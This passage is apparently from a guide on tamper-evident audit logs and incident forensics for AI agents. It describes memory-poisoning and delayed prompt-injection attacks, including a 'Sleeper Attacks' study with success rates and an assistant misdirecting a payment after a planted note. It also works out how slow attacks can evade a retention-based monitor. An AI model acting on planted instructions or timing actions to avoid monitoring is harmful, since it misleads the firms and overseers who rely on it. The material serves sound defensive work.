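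The toy function is too weak for real use because it keeps only three digits, so it would miss a change from £8,400 to £7,400. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result. They also need a fixed rule for turning a record into bytes, because otherwise a harmless change in field order would look like tampering. Sharif's draft specifies one such rule for JSON, a common text format for data. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format instead, because JSON can represent the same number in several ways.

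### What the chain misses

If someone deletes the record of the fourth payment and its fingerprint, the remaining three records still form an unbroken chain. Under Sharif's draft, each session therefore ends with a closing record, which should include the number of records, and monitoring systems look for sessions that lack one. An attacker who controls the machine could write a false closing record, so the recorder also needs to send the latest count and fingerprint to another machine at regular intervals. If it sends them every minute, even when nothing has happened, the other machine can detect the loss of anything more than about a minute old. A missing message also indicates that the recorder has stopped.

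In the payment example, the editor can replace 825 with 265 and 835 with 915, and the altered log then passes every check. Anyone can calculate a hash, so a plain chain doesn't protect against someone who can write to the whole file. The recorder can add a message authentication code (MAC), a fingerprint that requires a secret key to calculate. But the logging machine has to hold that key, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets it too.

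Forward-secure keys limit the damage. Bellare and Yee defined the aim in 1997: someone who breaks in today should not be able to forge yesterday's records. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, achieve it by changing the key after each record. The logging machine and a trusted machine first share a secret key A_0. For each record j, the logging machine then calculates

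Z_j = MAC(A_j, h_j) and A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

and erases A_j. The hash function can't be run backwards, so an intruder who arrives after record 1,000 finds A_1001 but can't recover any earlier key. The intruder can delete the first 1,000 records but can't forge replacements, and the trusted machine, which can calculate every key from A_0, will notice at its next check. If the intruder arrives while the machine is still writing a record, that record's key is exposed.

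The method depends on keeping A_0 away from anyone with a motive to rewrite the log. It can detect deletion but not prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey write that prevention needs hardware whose records can't be erased, such as write-once discs or a paper printout. They add that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to the trusted machine does not need their scheme, because it can send each record there immediately. Most agents in data centres have such a connection. Forward-secure keys are more useful for agents on laptops or other devices that work offline, and for records waiting to be uploaded.

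Forward-secure keys protect the log only if the logging machine was trustworthy until someone broke in. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead treats the log's operator as untrustworthy from the start. Outsiders then have to check the log themselves, and with a plain chain they would have to process every record between two checks.

A Merkle tree makes the checks much smaller. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F. Hashing A with B gives C, hashing D with F gives G, and hashing C with G gives the root, the single value at the top. To prove that the third record is in the log, the operator supplies the record with F and C. The auditor hashes the record to get D, hashes D with F to get G, hashes C with G, and compares the result with the root. The proof needs one hash per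 level, and the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of records. A million records need about 20 hashes (log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

A proof of this kind shows that a record belongs to one version of the log. An operator could still show one version to a customer and another to a regulator, each with its own valid root. Crosby and Wallach add a second, equally compact proof that a newer root includes everything an older root covered. An operator who has changed earlier records can't produce this proof. But someone has to keep the older root and request the proof, and auditors have to compare the roots they received. Without these checks, a Merkle tree gives no more protection than an unchecked hash chain.

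**No outside copy of the root.** Auditors need old roots to be stored where the operator can't change them. Publishing a root in such a place is called anchoring. A timestamping authority can sign the root together with the time, which Sharif recommends for the more strictly verified agents. Two organisations that don't trust each other can also store each other's roots. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) developed this approach for services with separate histories. One organisation could then rewrite its log unnoticed only if the other changed its log too. An anchor protects only the records that existed when the operator made it, so an intruder can still rewrite anything logged since the last anchor.

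Hashes, keys and anchors do not help with **an event that was never recorded or a record that was false when written**, because they protect only what the recorder wrote. The practical remedy is a second recorder, run by someone else at another of the four capture points. An investigator could use the bank's log, for example, to find a payment that the gateway's log omitted or listed with a false amount. Bindschaedler and colleagues also propose running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running, so that an outsider could check that nobody had modified the recorder. They have not built this, and it would not cover traffic that bypasses the gateway.

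### Agent Flight Recorder and its blockchain anchor

Agent Flight Recorder, the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, combines most of these techniques. It intercepts each tool call, writes a structured record and links it into a hash chain. After every 100 records it builds a Merkle tree with root M_t and joins that root to the previous batch:

R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1))

It then publishes R_t, a 32-byte value, on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. The operator keeps the contents of the records in encrypted form. Each record has its own key, so the operator can show an auditor three records out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

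Recording takes little time and storage. In a test with 10,000 synthetic events, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The abstract gives these as the amounts the system adds, but plain logging alone took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes in the paper's measurements, so the increase is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. One event in a hundred takes much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because it completes a batch and the recorder then prepares a blockchain transaction. The pattern was similar on recordings of a real coding agent, although those contained only 38 events.

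Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 events in four ways, at ten positions each:

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Write a second history from some point on | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last record, because no later record refers to it. The detections all depend on the attacker leaving some fingerprint unchanged. If the attacker recalculates everything after the edit, neither a chain nor a Merkle tree detects the change without an outside reference, as the bottom row shows. There were no false alarms. The percentages come from single runs of a deterministic program on invented data, so they confirm that the design works as intended but don't measure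 how it would fare against a skilled intruder.

Any outside copy of the roots would have produced the same 100%. The conventional choice is a transparency log, a public Merkle-tree log like those already used for website certificates. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is better when two organisations have a dispute and didn't agree beforehand on whose log to trust, but they did not test this. Their finding that only the blockchain version allowed neutral verification follows from their choice of configurations, none of which used a transparency log or a timestamping authority.

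The case for the blockchain is also limited because a verifier still depends on the operator to identify the recorder's blockchain address and to provide the records, which the operator may lose or withhold. The operator can also delay publishing, so someone has to watch for late anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for partners who have agreed on an auditor. A transparency log or timestamping authority would be the sensible choice for the invoice assistant, since disputes would likely be with the operator's own bank and suppliers.

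Cost is not the main obstacle. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 transactions on a test network and projected that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, a record would stay exposed for up to 100 seconds before its batch was anchored. Batches of ten would shorten this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the low-fee network to about $23.

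### The questions NIST has asked

NIST has not yet set requirements for agents' audit trails. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and invited comments until 2 April. Its questions on auditing are how agents can log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to ensure non-repudiation and tie actions back to human authorisation. Non-repudiation means that a party can't credibly deny what it did or approved.

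Existing techniques can make a log verifiable but not "tamper-proof." The requirement's wording also describes agents as writing their own logs. Establishing intent is harder still, because a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acted.

The gateway's signature proves only what the gateway recorded, so it isn't enough to tie an action to a person. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver's own signature or token cover the specific action. If the bookkeeper had signed "change Larch Printing from 9020 to 4471", she could not later claim to have approved something else. Booth and colleagues also want to track where user prompts and other inputs come from, so that a policy check can use an instruction's origin before the agent acts on it. Such a check could have stopped the Larch update because the new number came from an outside email.

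## Setting retention, access and privacy

Deleting old records limits what a thief or a curious employee can find in them, but it also limits how slow an attack the defender can detect. If an attack has k parts spaced d days apart, it spans (k − 1)d days. A log that keeps records for R days holds at most

⌊R/d⌋ + 1

of those parts at once, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

### Six parts, two weeks apart

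If someone extracts a firm's organisation chart from its assistant in six sessions, one every 14 days, the attack spans 5 × 14 = 70 days.

| Day | Part | Parts in a 30-day log | Parts in a 90-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 28 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 42 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 56 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 70 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

If the firm's correlator needs four related requests from one user before it raises an alarm, it will never raise one from the 30-day log. With 45 days of records, it could raise one on day 42, before the last two parts arrived.

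To evade a rule that needs m parts of an attack in a log kept for R days, an attacker has to leave more than R/(m − 1) days between parts. An attack with k parts then takes more than R(k − 1)/(m − 1) days. If the attack has six parts and the rule needs four, that is 50 days with a 30-day log and 608 days with a one-year log. Slow attacks are still possible with longer retention, but an organisation chart would be out of date after 20 months, and few attackers can wait that long for it.

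Reconstructing an attack requires keeping logs for longer than detecting it does, because someone has to notice the damage first. If the firm notices three weeks after the last part of the attack, the first session is already 91 days old. Saved notes can make this gap much longer, because the assistant may load a preference in January that it saved from a newsletter the previous March. The firm should therefore keep the source text of each note for as long as the note exists.

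### Keeping a summary after the content has gone

A firm can keep the full content of sessions briefly and a small summary of each session for much longer. The summary might hold a pseudonym for the user, the date, the tools the agent called, the kinds of data it returned and the hashes of any outside documents. A correlator can group these summaries by entity, for example to list what each user has obtained so far. At 0.8 megabytes of distinct text per session, 1,000 sessions a day produce about 292 gigabytes a year, whereas summaries of one kilobyte each produce 0.37 gigabytes. A firm can afford to store either amount, so the better reason to use summaries is that they expose less about people.

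The summary alone leaves out most of what an investigator needs to explain an action. For the change to Larch Printing's bank account, it might read "3 June: read outside mail, changed payee details". That shows that the assistant read a stranger's mail before the change, but not whether the mail asked for the change or the assistant copied a number from another invoice. The investigator also can't run a new detector over deleted text. If a classifier wrongly labelled the session "probing for credentials", neither the investigator nor the user can show the error.

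The firm can reduce this loss by using the summaries to decide which content to keep. In the six-part attack, a rule applied to the summaries is triggered on day 42, when a 30-day content store still holds the second, third and fourth sessions but has lost the first. If two related requests suspended deletion for that user, the firm would still have the first session too. But many new employees ask two questions about who runs which team, so the suspension should lapse if nothing more happens within, say, 60 days.

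Model providers already keep classification scores for longer than content. Under its consumer terms of October 2025, Anthropic kept conversations that its safety systems had flagged for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven. These longer periods apply only once something flags a session, which may never happen in a slow attack.

### A schedule with reasons

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* gives typical retention periods of 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs and one to seven years for compliance logs. AWS assigns incident investigation to the operational logs, but 30 days is too short for the six-part attack. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. They recommend a longer default for agents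 that help with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account.

The firm with the invoice assistant could use this schedule:

| Records | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging traces | 14 days | Developers need them only while they work on a fault |
| Full content: inputs, arguments, results, reasoning | 100 days | A 70-day attack, three weeks to notice it and a small margin |
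| Actions, permissions and approvals | 13 months | An annual audit can cover the whole year |
| Session summaries | 13 months | A six-part attack would need almost 22 months to evade a four-part rule |
| Text behind a saved note | The life of the note plus 100 days | The note may cause an action at any time |
| Records under a legal hold | Until the person in charge releases them | An investigation or dispute may need them |

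The periods are examples, and a firm that expects slower attacks can recalculate them.

A legal hold suspends deletion of records that an investigation or court case may need. It needs to be placed quickly because logs begin to roll over as soon as an incident occurs, says Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what data left a company, and they are usually the first to disappear. Some clients have told Wityak after three days that they couldn't find their logs or had never stored them.

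If Larch complains on 10 July about the change of 3 June, the firm should do the following the same day:

1. Suspend deletion for the assistant, the users involved and the Larch account, including any scheduled destruction of encryption keys.
2. Search for the suspicious mail's hash and extend the hold to every session in which an agent read it.
3. Copy the records with the shortest lives, such as firewall logs, and ask outside providers to preserve theirs.
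4. Write down who ordered the hold, what it covers and when someone will review it.

Without a hold, the firm would keep its own copy of the session until 11 September, but the model provider may have deleted its copy by 3 July.

### What model providers keep

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use, which can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer where the law requires, among other exceptions. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless the customer uses a service with longer storage, the two have agreed otherwise, or Anthropic needs the data to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. A provider that relied on this content alone would never have more than three parts of the six-part attack at once.

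Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and responses, except for reasons such as legal duties. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers. The contract leaves investigators without an outside copy to compare with the customer's own log, and Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible. They suggest strict eligibility rules for such contracts to reduce misuse.

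Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required organisations with zero-retention contracts to accept retention if they want to use its most capable models, which are Mythos-class models and later models that it designates as similar. The required period is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Customers turn retention on for each workspace that will use these models, and their other workspaces keep zero retention.

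Some products keep records for much longer. Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives organisations access to records of their use, has an activity feed that goes back six years. Anthropic also stores transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions on users' own machines for six years by default, but the Compliance API does not capture these sessions if zero retention applies. Google's logs of access to data in Vertex AI, its platform for running models, are off by default, so a firm that switches them on after an incident will have no log of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives their retention as 30 to 400 days, depending on the configuration.

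Providers keep these logs for their own purposes and can change the terms, so a firm should record the full content of its agents' sessions at its own harness or gateway. The firm can still do this under a zero-retention contract.

### The EU's minimum and its limits

The EU's AI Act has three articles on logs, which apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, but does not oblige anyone to keep every log for that long. The events must be relevant to one of three purposes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces: identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation in use.

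Two other articles set the retention period. Article 19, as published by activeMind.legal, covers providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use one. Providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions that must keep records under EU financial law keep the logs as part of those records.

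The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants matches one of these examples, while an assistant that only pays invoices matches none. The Act doesn't specify whether logs must hold the full text, so a checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers whether developers record only metadata or the full payload, and whether they record calls to outside models. On a plain reading, a firm has to keep full prompts too if its high-risk system logs them automatically, so any firm with a high-risk agent should take legal advice before applying the 100-day period above.

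None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, kept the wording of the three articles but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

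Guidance on these rules often contains mistakes. Sharif's draft log format attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 and gives August 2026 as the start date. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) cites Article 18 for logs, but that article covers technical documentation and similar documents, which providers must keep for ten years, as *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out.

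Two principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit the personal data an organisation may keep, including in logs, but neither sets a fixed retention period. Data minimisation (Article 5(1)(c)) allows the organisation to hold only the personal data its purpose requires. Storage limitation (Article 5(1)(e)) allows it to keep that data in a form that identifies people for no longer than the purpose requires.

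The AI Act therefore sets a minimum retention period for certain logs, while the GDPR requires the firm to justify the personal data in them and any further time it keeps them. The easiest way to satisfy both is to put as little personal data as possible in the records the firm keeps longest. The attack-pace calculation can also help justify a retention period. For example, "We keep content for 100 days to investigate attacks of up to six parts at two-week intervals" gives a regulator a purpose and a number to examine, which "in case we need it" does not.

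*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) describes organisations that keep every log to be safe, because the GDPR lets them use logs as evidence of compliance. In 2022 Belgian regulators reprimanded one organisation for storing too much information about people's deletion requests in its logs. The paper advises setting an expiry date for logs and keeping deleted data out of them.

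### Deleting one person's data from a hash chain

Deleting a record breaks the hash chain that protects the log. Sharif proposes replacing the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the original record's identifier, time, hash and place in the chain, so that an auditor can accept the break. An insider could also use a tombstone to remove evidence and cite privacy as the reason. A second person should approve each tombstone, and a copy of the approval should go to a machine that the insider doesn't control.

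The hash can also reveal what the firm deleted. Sharif's claim that nobody can reverse it to recover the content holds only for content that nobody can guess. An eight-digit bank account number has 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them within minutes to find the match. The firm can prevent this by using a keyed hash and destroying the key when it deletes the content.

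A neater method is to encrypt the content, put only the hash of the encrypted text in the chain, and destroy the decryption key when the content expires. Agent Flight Recorder supports this kind of deletion, but it derives each record's key from a shared key that covers a longer period. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that destroying one record's key is useless while the shared key exists, because anyone who has the shared key can derive the record's key again. Destroying the shared key makes every record from that period unreadable unless the operator first re-encrypts those it wants to keep. Using a separate random key for each user and month would avoid this problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does may depend on the country and on whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

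### Protecting the log store

A log that stores the full content of an agent's sessions is a valuable target. The invoice assistant's log contains the firm's mail, its suppliers' bank details and any password that appeared in a tool result. The firm otherwise keeps these in separate systems with separate permissions, but a thief who copies the log gets them all.

AWS recommends redacting personal data before it is stored, and says this is the only point where redaction is reliable. This is right for passwords and access keys, because an investigator needs to know which credential the agent used but not the secret itself. For other data, redaction can destroy the evidence. If the firm had removed every account number, nobody could have traced the number ending 4471 back to the outside mail. Software can instead use a secret key to turn each account number into a token. The same number always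 produces the same token, so an investigator can follow it from the mail to the payee record without seeing the number. Automatic filters will miss some secrets, so the stored text still needs encryption.

Encrypting each field separately lets different people read different parts of a record. A correlator may need only the time, the tool and the user's pseudonym, so the mail and the reasoning text can stay encrypted. The recorder can encrypt those two fields with a public key, which can't decrypt anything, while a separate team holds the private key. An intruder who takes over the recorder can then read new content as it arrives, but not the months of content already stored.

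Access should depend on a stated purpose. At the invoice firm, developers could see debugging traces, and the correlator could read summaries. An investigator who had a case number and a colleague's approval could open the full content of particular sessions for a limited time. The assistant should have no access to the log store, since a prompt injection could make it search the log for passwords.

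Every search of the audit logs and every record opened should produce an entry in a separate access log that the person viewing the records can't edit. Someone outside the investigating team should review this access log for signs of misuse, such as an employee opening a colleague's sessions without a case number.

For audit trails, AWS recommends the compliance mode of its Object Lock feature, which prevents anyone from altering or deleting a file until a set date. This suits hashes and approval records, but if the firm puts readable mail in the same storage, it can't honour a deletion request until the lock expires.

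### The objection to long-term profiles

These controls reduce the risk of theft and casual snooping, but the firm still assembles a history of each user. Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant about sick pay in March, parental leave in April and notice periods in May. A monitor that checks one session at a time would find nothing unusual, but someone reading her full history could suspect that she is pregnant and thinking of leaving. Detecting slow attacks requires connecting a user's sessions in this way, and her privacy depended on nobody doing so.

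Nearly all the people a monitoring system profiles are innocent. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, a service with a million users has to profile 999,900 honest people to find 100 attackers. A history kept for security can also be used for other purposes, and a manager may ask for it during a dispute or a round of redundancies. Employees who suspect this may stop asking the agent about their rights. If a summary of a user's activity contains a mistake, the original content needed to correct it may already have been deleted.

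A defender can reply that the correlator could record only requests for credentials, payment details or staff structure, and ignore questions about leave. The firm could also restrict the history to agents with dangerous tools, and give the list that links pseudonyms to names to someone who opens it only after an alarm. Detection also protects the privacy of the employees and customers whose data an attacker would steal.

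Another approach is to try to extend detection beyond single exchanges without the provider holding the content. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, OpenAI has designed a system called Private Safety Processing that finds patterns across related interactions and returns only limited safety signals. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or under customer-controlled encryption keys. Anthropic, by contrast, requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models.

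These measures limit the harm but leave much of the objection unanswered. A slow attack can consist of requests that nobody thought to include, so every exclusion that protects honest users also gives attackers a way to avoid detection. A pseudonym protects someone only while the organisation chooses not to look up whose it is. Keeping the content with the customer makes it hard for a provider to check whether a signal was right, and if the customer is the attacker, the attacker controls the evidence.

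Employees should at least know that a history of their agent sessions exists. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and a firm can do the same for any agent whose sessions it correlates. It can also show each person their own summary and let them dispute a label before the content behind it is deleted. Seeing what the detector has recorded could help an attacker avoid it, so the firm may have to withhold the scoring rules, even from the people they affect.

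## Reconstructing an incident from the log

On 22 April, in its 40th session, the invoice assistant pays a £600 van deposit into the wrong account. The owner asked it to book a van for a trade fair and pay the deposit, but didn't give an account number. A week later the hire firm, Castle Vans, says it has received nothing. The assistant got the account number from a document it read in session 3, seven weeks earlier, but the log of session 40 doesn't contain that document.

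An investigation of a case like this has seven steps:

1. Preserve the logs and the agent's state.
2. Fix the first known bad action.
3. Align the clocks and build a timeline.
4. Trace backward to the inputs that could have caused the action.
5. Trace forward to everything those inputs affected.
6. Test rival explanations.
7. Report each finding with a stated confidence.

### Securing the evidence and a starting point

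A legal hold stops the firm's systems from deleting records, but the assistant can still overwrite its notes. The firm should therefore pause the assistant and its scheduled tasks, and withdraw its access to the bank. The investigator then copies the memory store, the skills, the scheduled tasks and the harness's code and settings, records a hash of each copy, and works only from the copies. Nobody should ask the assistant to explain the payment or delete the bad note yet, because either request would start a new session that could change its memory.

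Ezell and colleagues divide the information investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools. Their activity logs include the inputs and outputs of each part of the harness, such as a filter for hostile text, so an investigator can find out whether the filter missed a hostile document or never received it. The developer's change logs can show whether the problem began with an update. Some facts may be available only from the user, such as the permissions they gave the agent and the settings of the accounts it used.

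The first known bad action is the earliest one that evidence from outside the agent shows to be wrong. In this incident, it is the transfer at 14:06 on 22 April, because the bank's statement confirms the account number. The investigator also searches for earlier payments to the same account and, if there are any, uses the earliest as the new starting point.

### Building a timeline from several clocks

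The harness, the gateway and the bank each stamp records with their own clock. A difference of 90 seconds can make a note appear to be newer than the payment it caused. An investigator can calculate the difference from any request and reply that both sides logged. If the harness sends a request at t₁, the bank receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃, and the harness receives the reply at t₄, the bank's clock is ahead by

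((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2.

Suppose the harness sends a request at 14:06:00.0 and receives the reply at 14:06:00.8, while the bank's log records receiving the request at 14:07:32.3 and sending the reply at 14:07:32.5. The bank's clock is then about (92.3 + 91.7)/2 = 92 seconds ahead. The error is at most half the total time the messages spent in transit, or 0.3 seconds. Because clocks drift, the investigator should repeat the calculation for several dates. The timeline should show the original times beside the corrected ones and mark any period for which a log is missing.

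Links between records are better evidence of order than timestamps. If the context list for the transfer contains a note, the assistant must have saved that note before the transfer, even if the timestamps put it later.

### Tracing the transfer back to session 3

A timeline puts events in order but doesn't connect them. As *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, a log can show that a retrieval, a tool call and a memory write occurred without showing which memory item influenced an action. To find the candidates, an investigator needs a provenance graph, in which the records are nodes and the links between them are edges. Two types of edge are enough for this case:

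- "Was read before" connects an item to every action the agent took while that item was in its context.
- "Was written by" connects a stored item to the action that created it.

The method comes from operating-system forensics in the early 2000s, where the nodes were programs and files. If a program wrote a suspicious file, the possible causes included everything the program had read before then and whatever had started it. *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* (King, Mao and colleagues) applied the method across several machines and followed an event's effects as well as its causes.

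Backward tracing starts with the bad action, a, and repeatedly adds whatever lies one edge behind the records it has already found:

S₀ = {a}, S₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = Sᵢ ∪ P(Sᵢ)

where P(Sᵢ) is the set of records one edge earlier than those in Sᵢ. The search stops when a round adds nothing new. It ignores anything that happened too late to matter, such as an edit to a note after the agent had already used it.

For the van deposit, the relevant path through the graph is this:

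| Record | Session | Content | Field that leads further back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 40 | £600 to the account ending 7306 | Hash of the context list |
| Context list | 40 | Standing instructions, the owner's request, three saved notes, the van firm's quote | ID and version of each note |
| Note 88, version 1 | Memory | Deposits for fair vans go to the account ending 7306 | Session and step that wrote the note |
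| Memory write | 3 | The text of note 88 | Hash of the context list |
| Context list | 3 | The owner's request to summarise a guide for exhibitors, and the guide | Source of each item |
| Exhibitors' guide | 3 | A document from an outside website, with the number ending 7306 | None, because the trail leaves the firm's systems |

The investigator needs every field in the last column. If the harness had recorded only that it loaded three notes, the trail would end in session 40. If the memory write had no link to its context, the investigator would know when the assistant saved the number but not where it came from.

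### Everything in the context is a possible cause

A conventional program reads a settings file for a few fixed purposes, which an investigator can find by reading the code. With a language model, any sentence in the context could affect any action. A "was read before" edge therefore shows only that an item could have been a cause.

The number of possible causes grows quickly as an investigator traces an action back through earlier sessions. Suppose each session's context holds 40 items, including five notes that each came from a different earlier session. A payment then has 40 possible causes in its own session. Tracing the five notes to their sessions adds 200, and tracing the notes in those sessions adds another 1,000.

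*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reduces the number by drawing edges to individual arguments. In the van case, the account number would have an edge from note 88 and the amount would have one from the quote. An investigator can often create such edges afterwards by searching the candidates for the exact value. For example, "7306" appears in only one item in session 40. Searching doesn't work when the agent paraphrases what it read, or when a document affects which tool the agent chooses rather than the values it enters.

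Another way to narrow the search is to attach security information to the graph. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, record whether each item came from a trusted source and whether anyone authorised each action. An audit rule finds a suspicious node, traces backward to its source and forward to its effects, then checks whether the whole path breaks a security rule. They report that the system reconstructed attacks in four staged scenarios, including one with poisoned memory across sessions. They assume that the records are accurate and that nobody can tamper with them, so the results don't show how well the system would work with missing links.

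### Tracing forward from the document

Even after the investigator has found the guide, deleting note 88 may not be enough. Suppose the assistant loaded that note in session 27 while writing a checklist for the fair, and saved the checklist as note 131. The account number would then be in both notes, and a later session could use either.

Forward tracing follows the same edges in the other direction. The investigator searches every context list for the guide's hash, finds the notes and messages that the assistant wrote after reading it, and then finds the sessions that loaded those notes. This search also returns many harmless actions, because everything the assistant did with the guide in its context counts as possibly affected. The investigator can start with records that contain the number ending 7306, then check other payments and permission changes, and finally the remaining records.

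### How often planted content causes harm later

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how vulnerable agents are to what it calls Sleeper Attacks, in which planted content causes harm in a later request. The researchers built 1,896 test cases with simulated tools and ran them on seven models. The planted content was an instruction to act later, an instruction that first required the agent to get missing details from the user, or a false fact such as a wrong account number.

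The study compared three kinds of stored state: conversation history carried over to the next request, memory notes, and skills, which some agents can update themselves. In a baseline test, the attack had to succeed within a single request. The average success rates across the seven models were:

| Planted content | Single request | History | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction for later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
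| Instruction that needs details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. With an instruction planted in memory, the rate ranged from 3.7% for Qwen3.5-Flash to 80.2% for Gemini-3-Flash. Resistance to immediate attacks poorly predicted resistance to delayed ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro followed a planted instruction in 6.2% of single-request tests, but in 92.6% of tests where it was stored as a skill.

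An instruction planted in an agent's memory can succeed later even if it fails the first time. In the tests that planted an instruction in memory, agents wrote to memory in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4%. Li, Li and colleagues then retried the failed cases in which the agent had saved the content, using two models and sending another triggering request in a new session. With Qwen3.5-Plus, this raised the success rate among saved instructions from 41.0% to 85.6%.

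The percentages do not estimate how often such attacks happen in practice. The researchers wrote the later requests so that they would activate the planted content, and they left out tasks that could not be completed even when the user gave the harmful instruction directly. They also tested gaps of at most 20 requests, far fewer than the 37 sessions between the guide and the transfer. To check the simulation, they ran 150 cases on each of two models in OpenCode, a real agent framework, with working file, database and web tools. The attacks succeeded in about 40% of cases on both models.

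### A standing query for notes nobody has used yet

The delay between planting and harm gives the firm time to find a bad note. A standing query, which runs automatically whenever the assistant saves something, can look for notes that the assistant wrote with outside text in its context and that could affect a payment or a permission:

```sql
SELECT w.note_id, w.session_id, i.source
FROM note_writes AS w
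JOIN context_items AS i
  ON i.list_hash = w.context_list_hash
WHERE i.origin = 'outside'
  AND w.topic IN ('payment', 'recipient',
                  'permission', 'future action')
  AND w.approved_by IS NULL
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM note_reads AS r
    WHERE r.note_id = w.note_id);
```

The query would have returned note 88 on the day of session 3. The topic field holds a label that a classifier adds when the assistant saves a note. Without the condition on this field, the query would return almost every note saved by an assistant that reads outside mail all day. The last condition leaves out notes that a session has already loaded. An investigator can remove it to find notes that may already have caused harm.

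The firm can reduce false alarms further by comparing any account number in a note with its register of suppliers. It can also withhold a flagged note from later sessions until the owner approves it.

The query also needs to treat copies of outside content as outside content. Session 27 never loaded the guide, so its context list would show note 88 as an internal item unless the note was still marked as coming from outside. *Agent-Sentry* counts the consecutive untrusted retrievals behind a value and treats two or more as a sign that someone has laundered an injection. It treats unidentified sources as hostile. A similar rule would flag note 131.

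Some planted content will still get through. The classifier may mislabel a note, and an agent can store the same false fact in a skill or a shared file that the query doesn't cover.

### Replay as a test of cause

The matching account number is strong evidence that note 88 caused the wrong transfer, but a replay can test this directly. The investigator restores the context exactly as it was before the transfer and runs the model's next step many times, with and without the note. The harness must not carry out the tool calls, or the test could pay the deposit again.

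Suppose the model chooses the wrong account in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 without it. The note clearly made a difference. The investigator then repeats the runs with a harmless note of similar length in its place, to check that the content mattered and not just the change in the context. They apply the same test to session 3 by removing the sentence about deposits from the guide and checking whether the assistant still saves the number.

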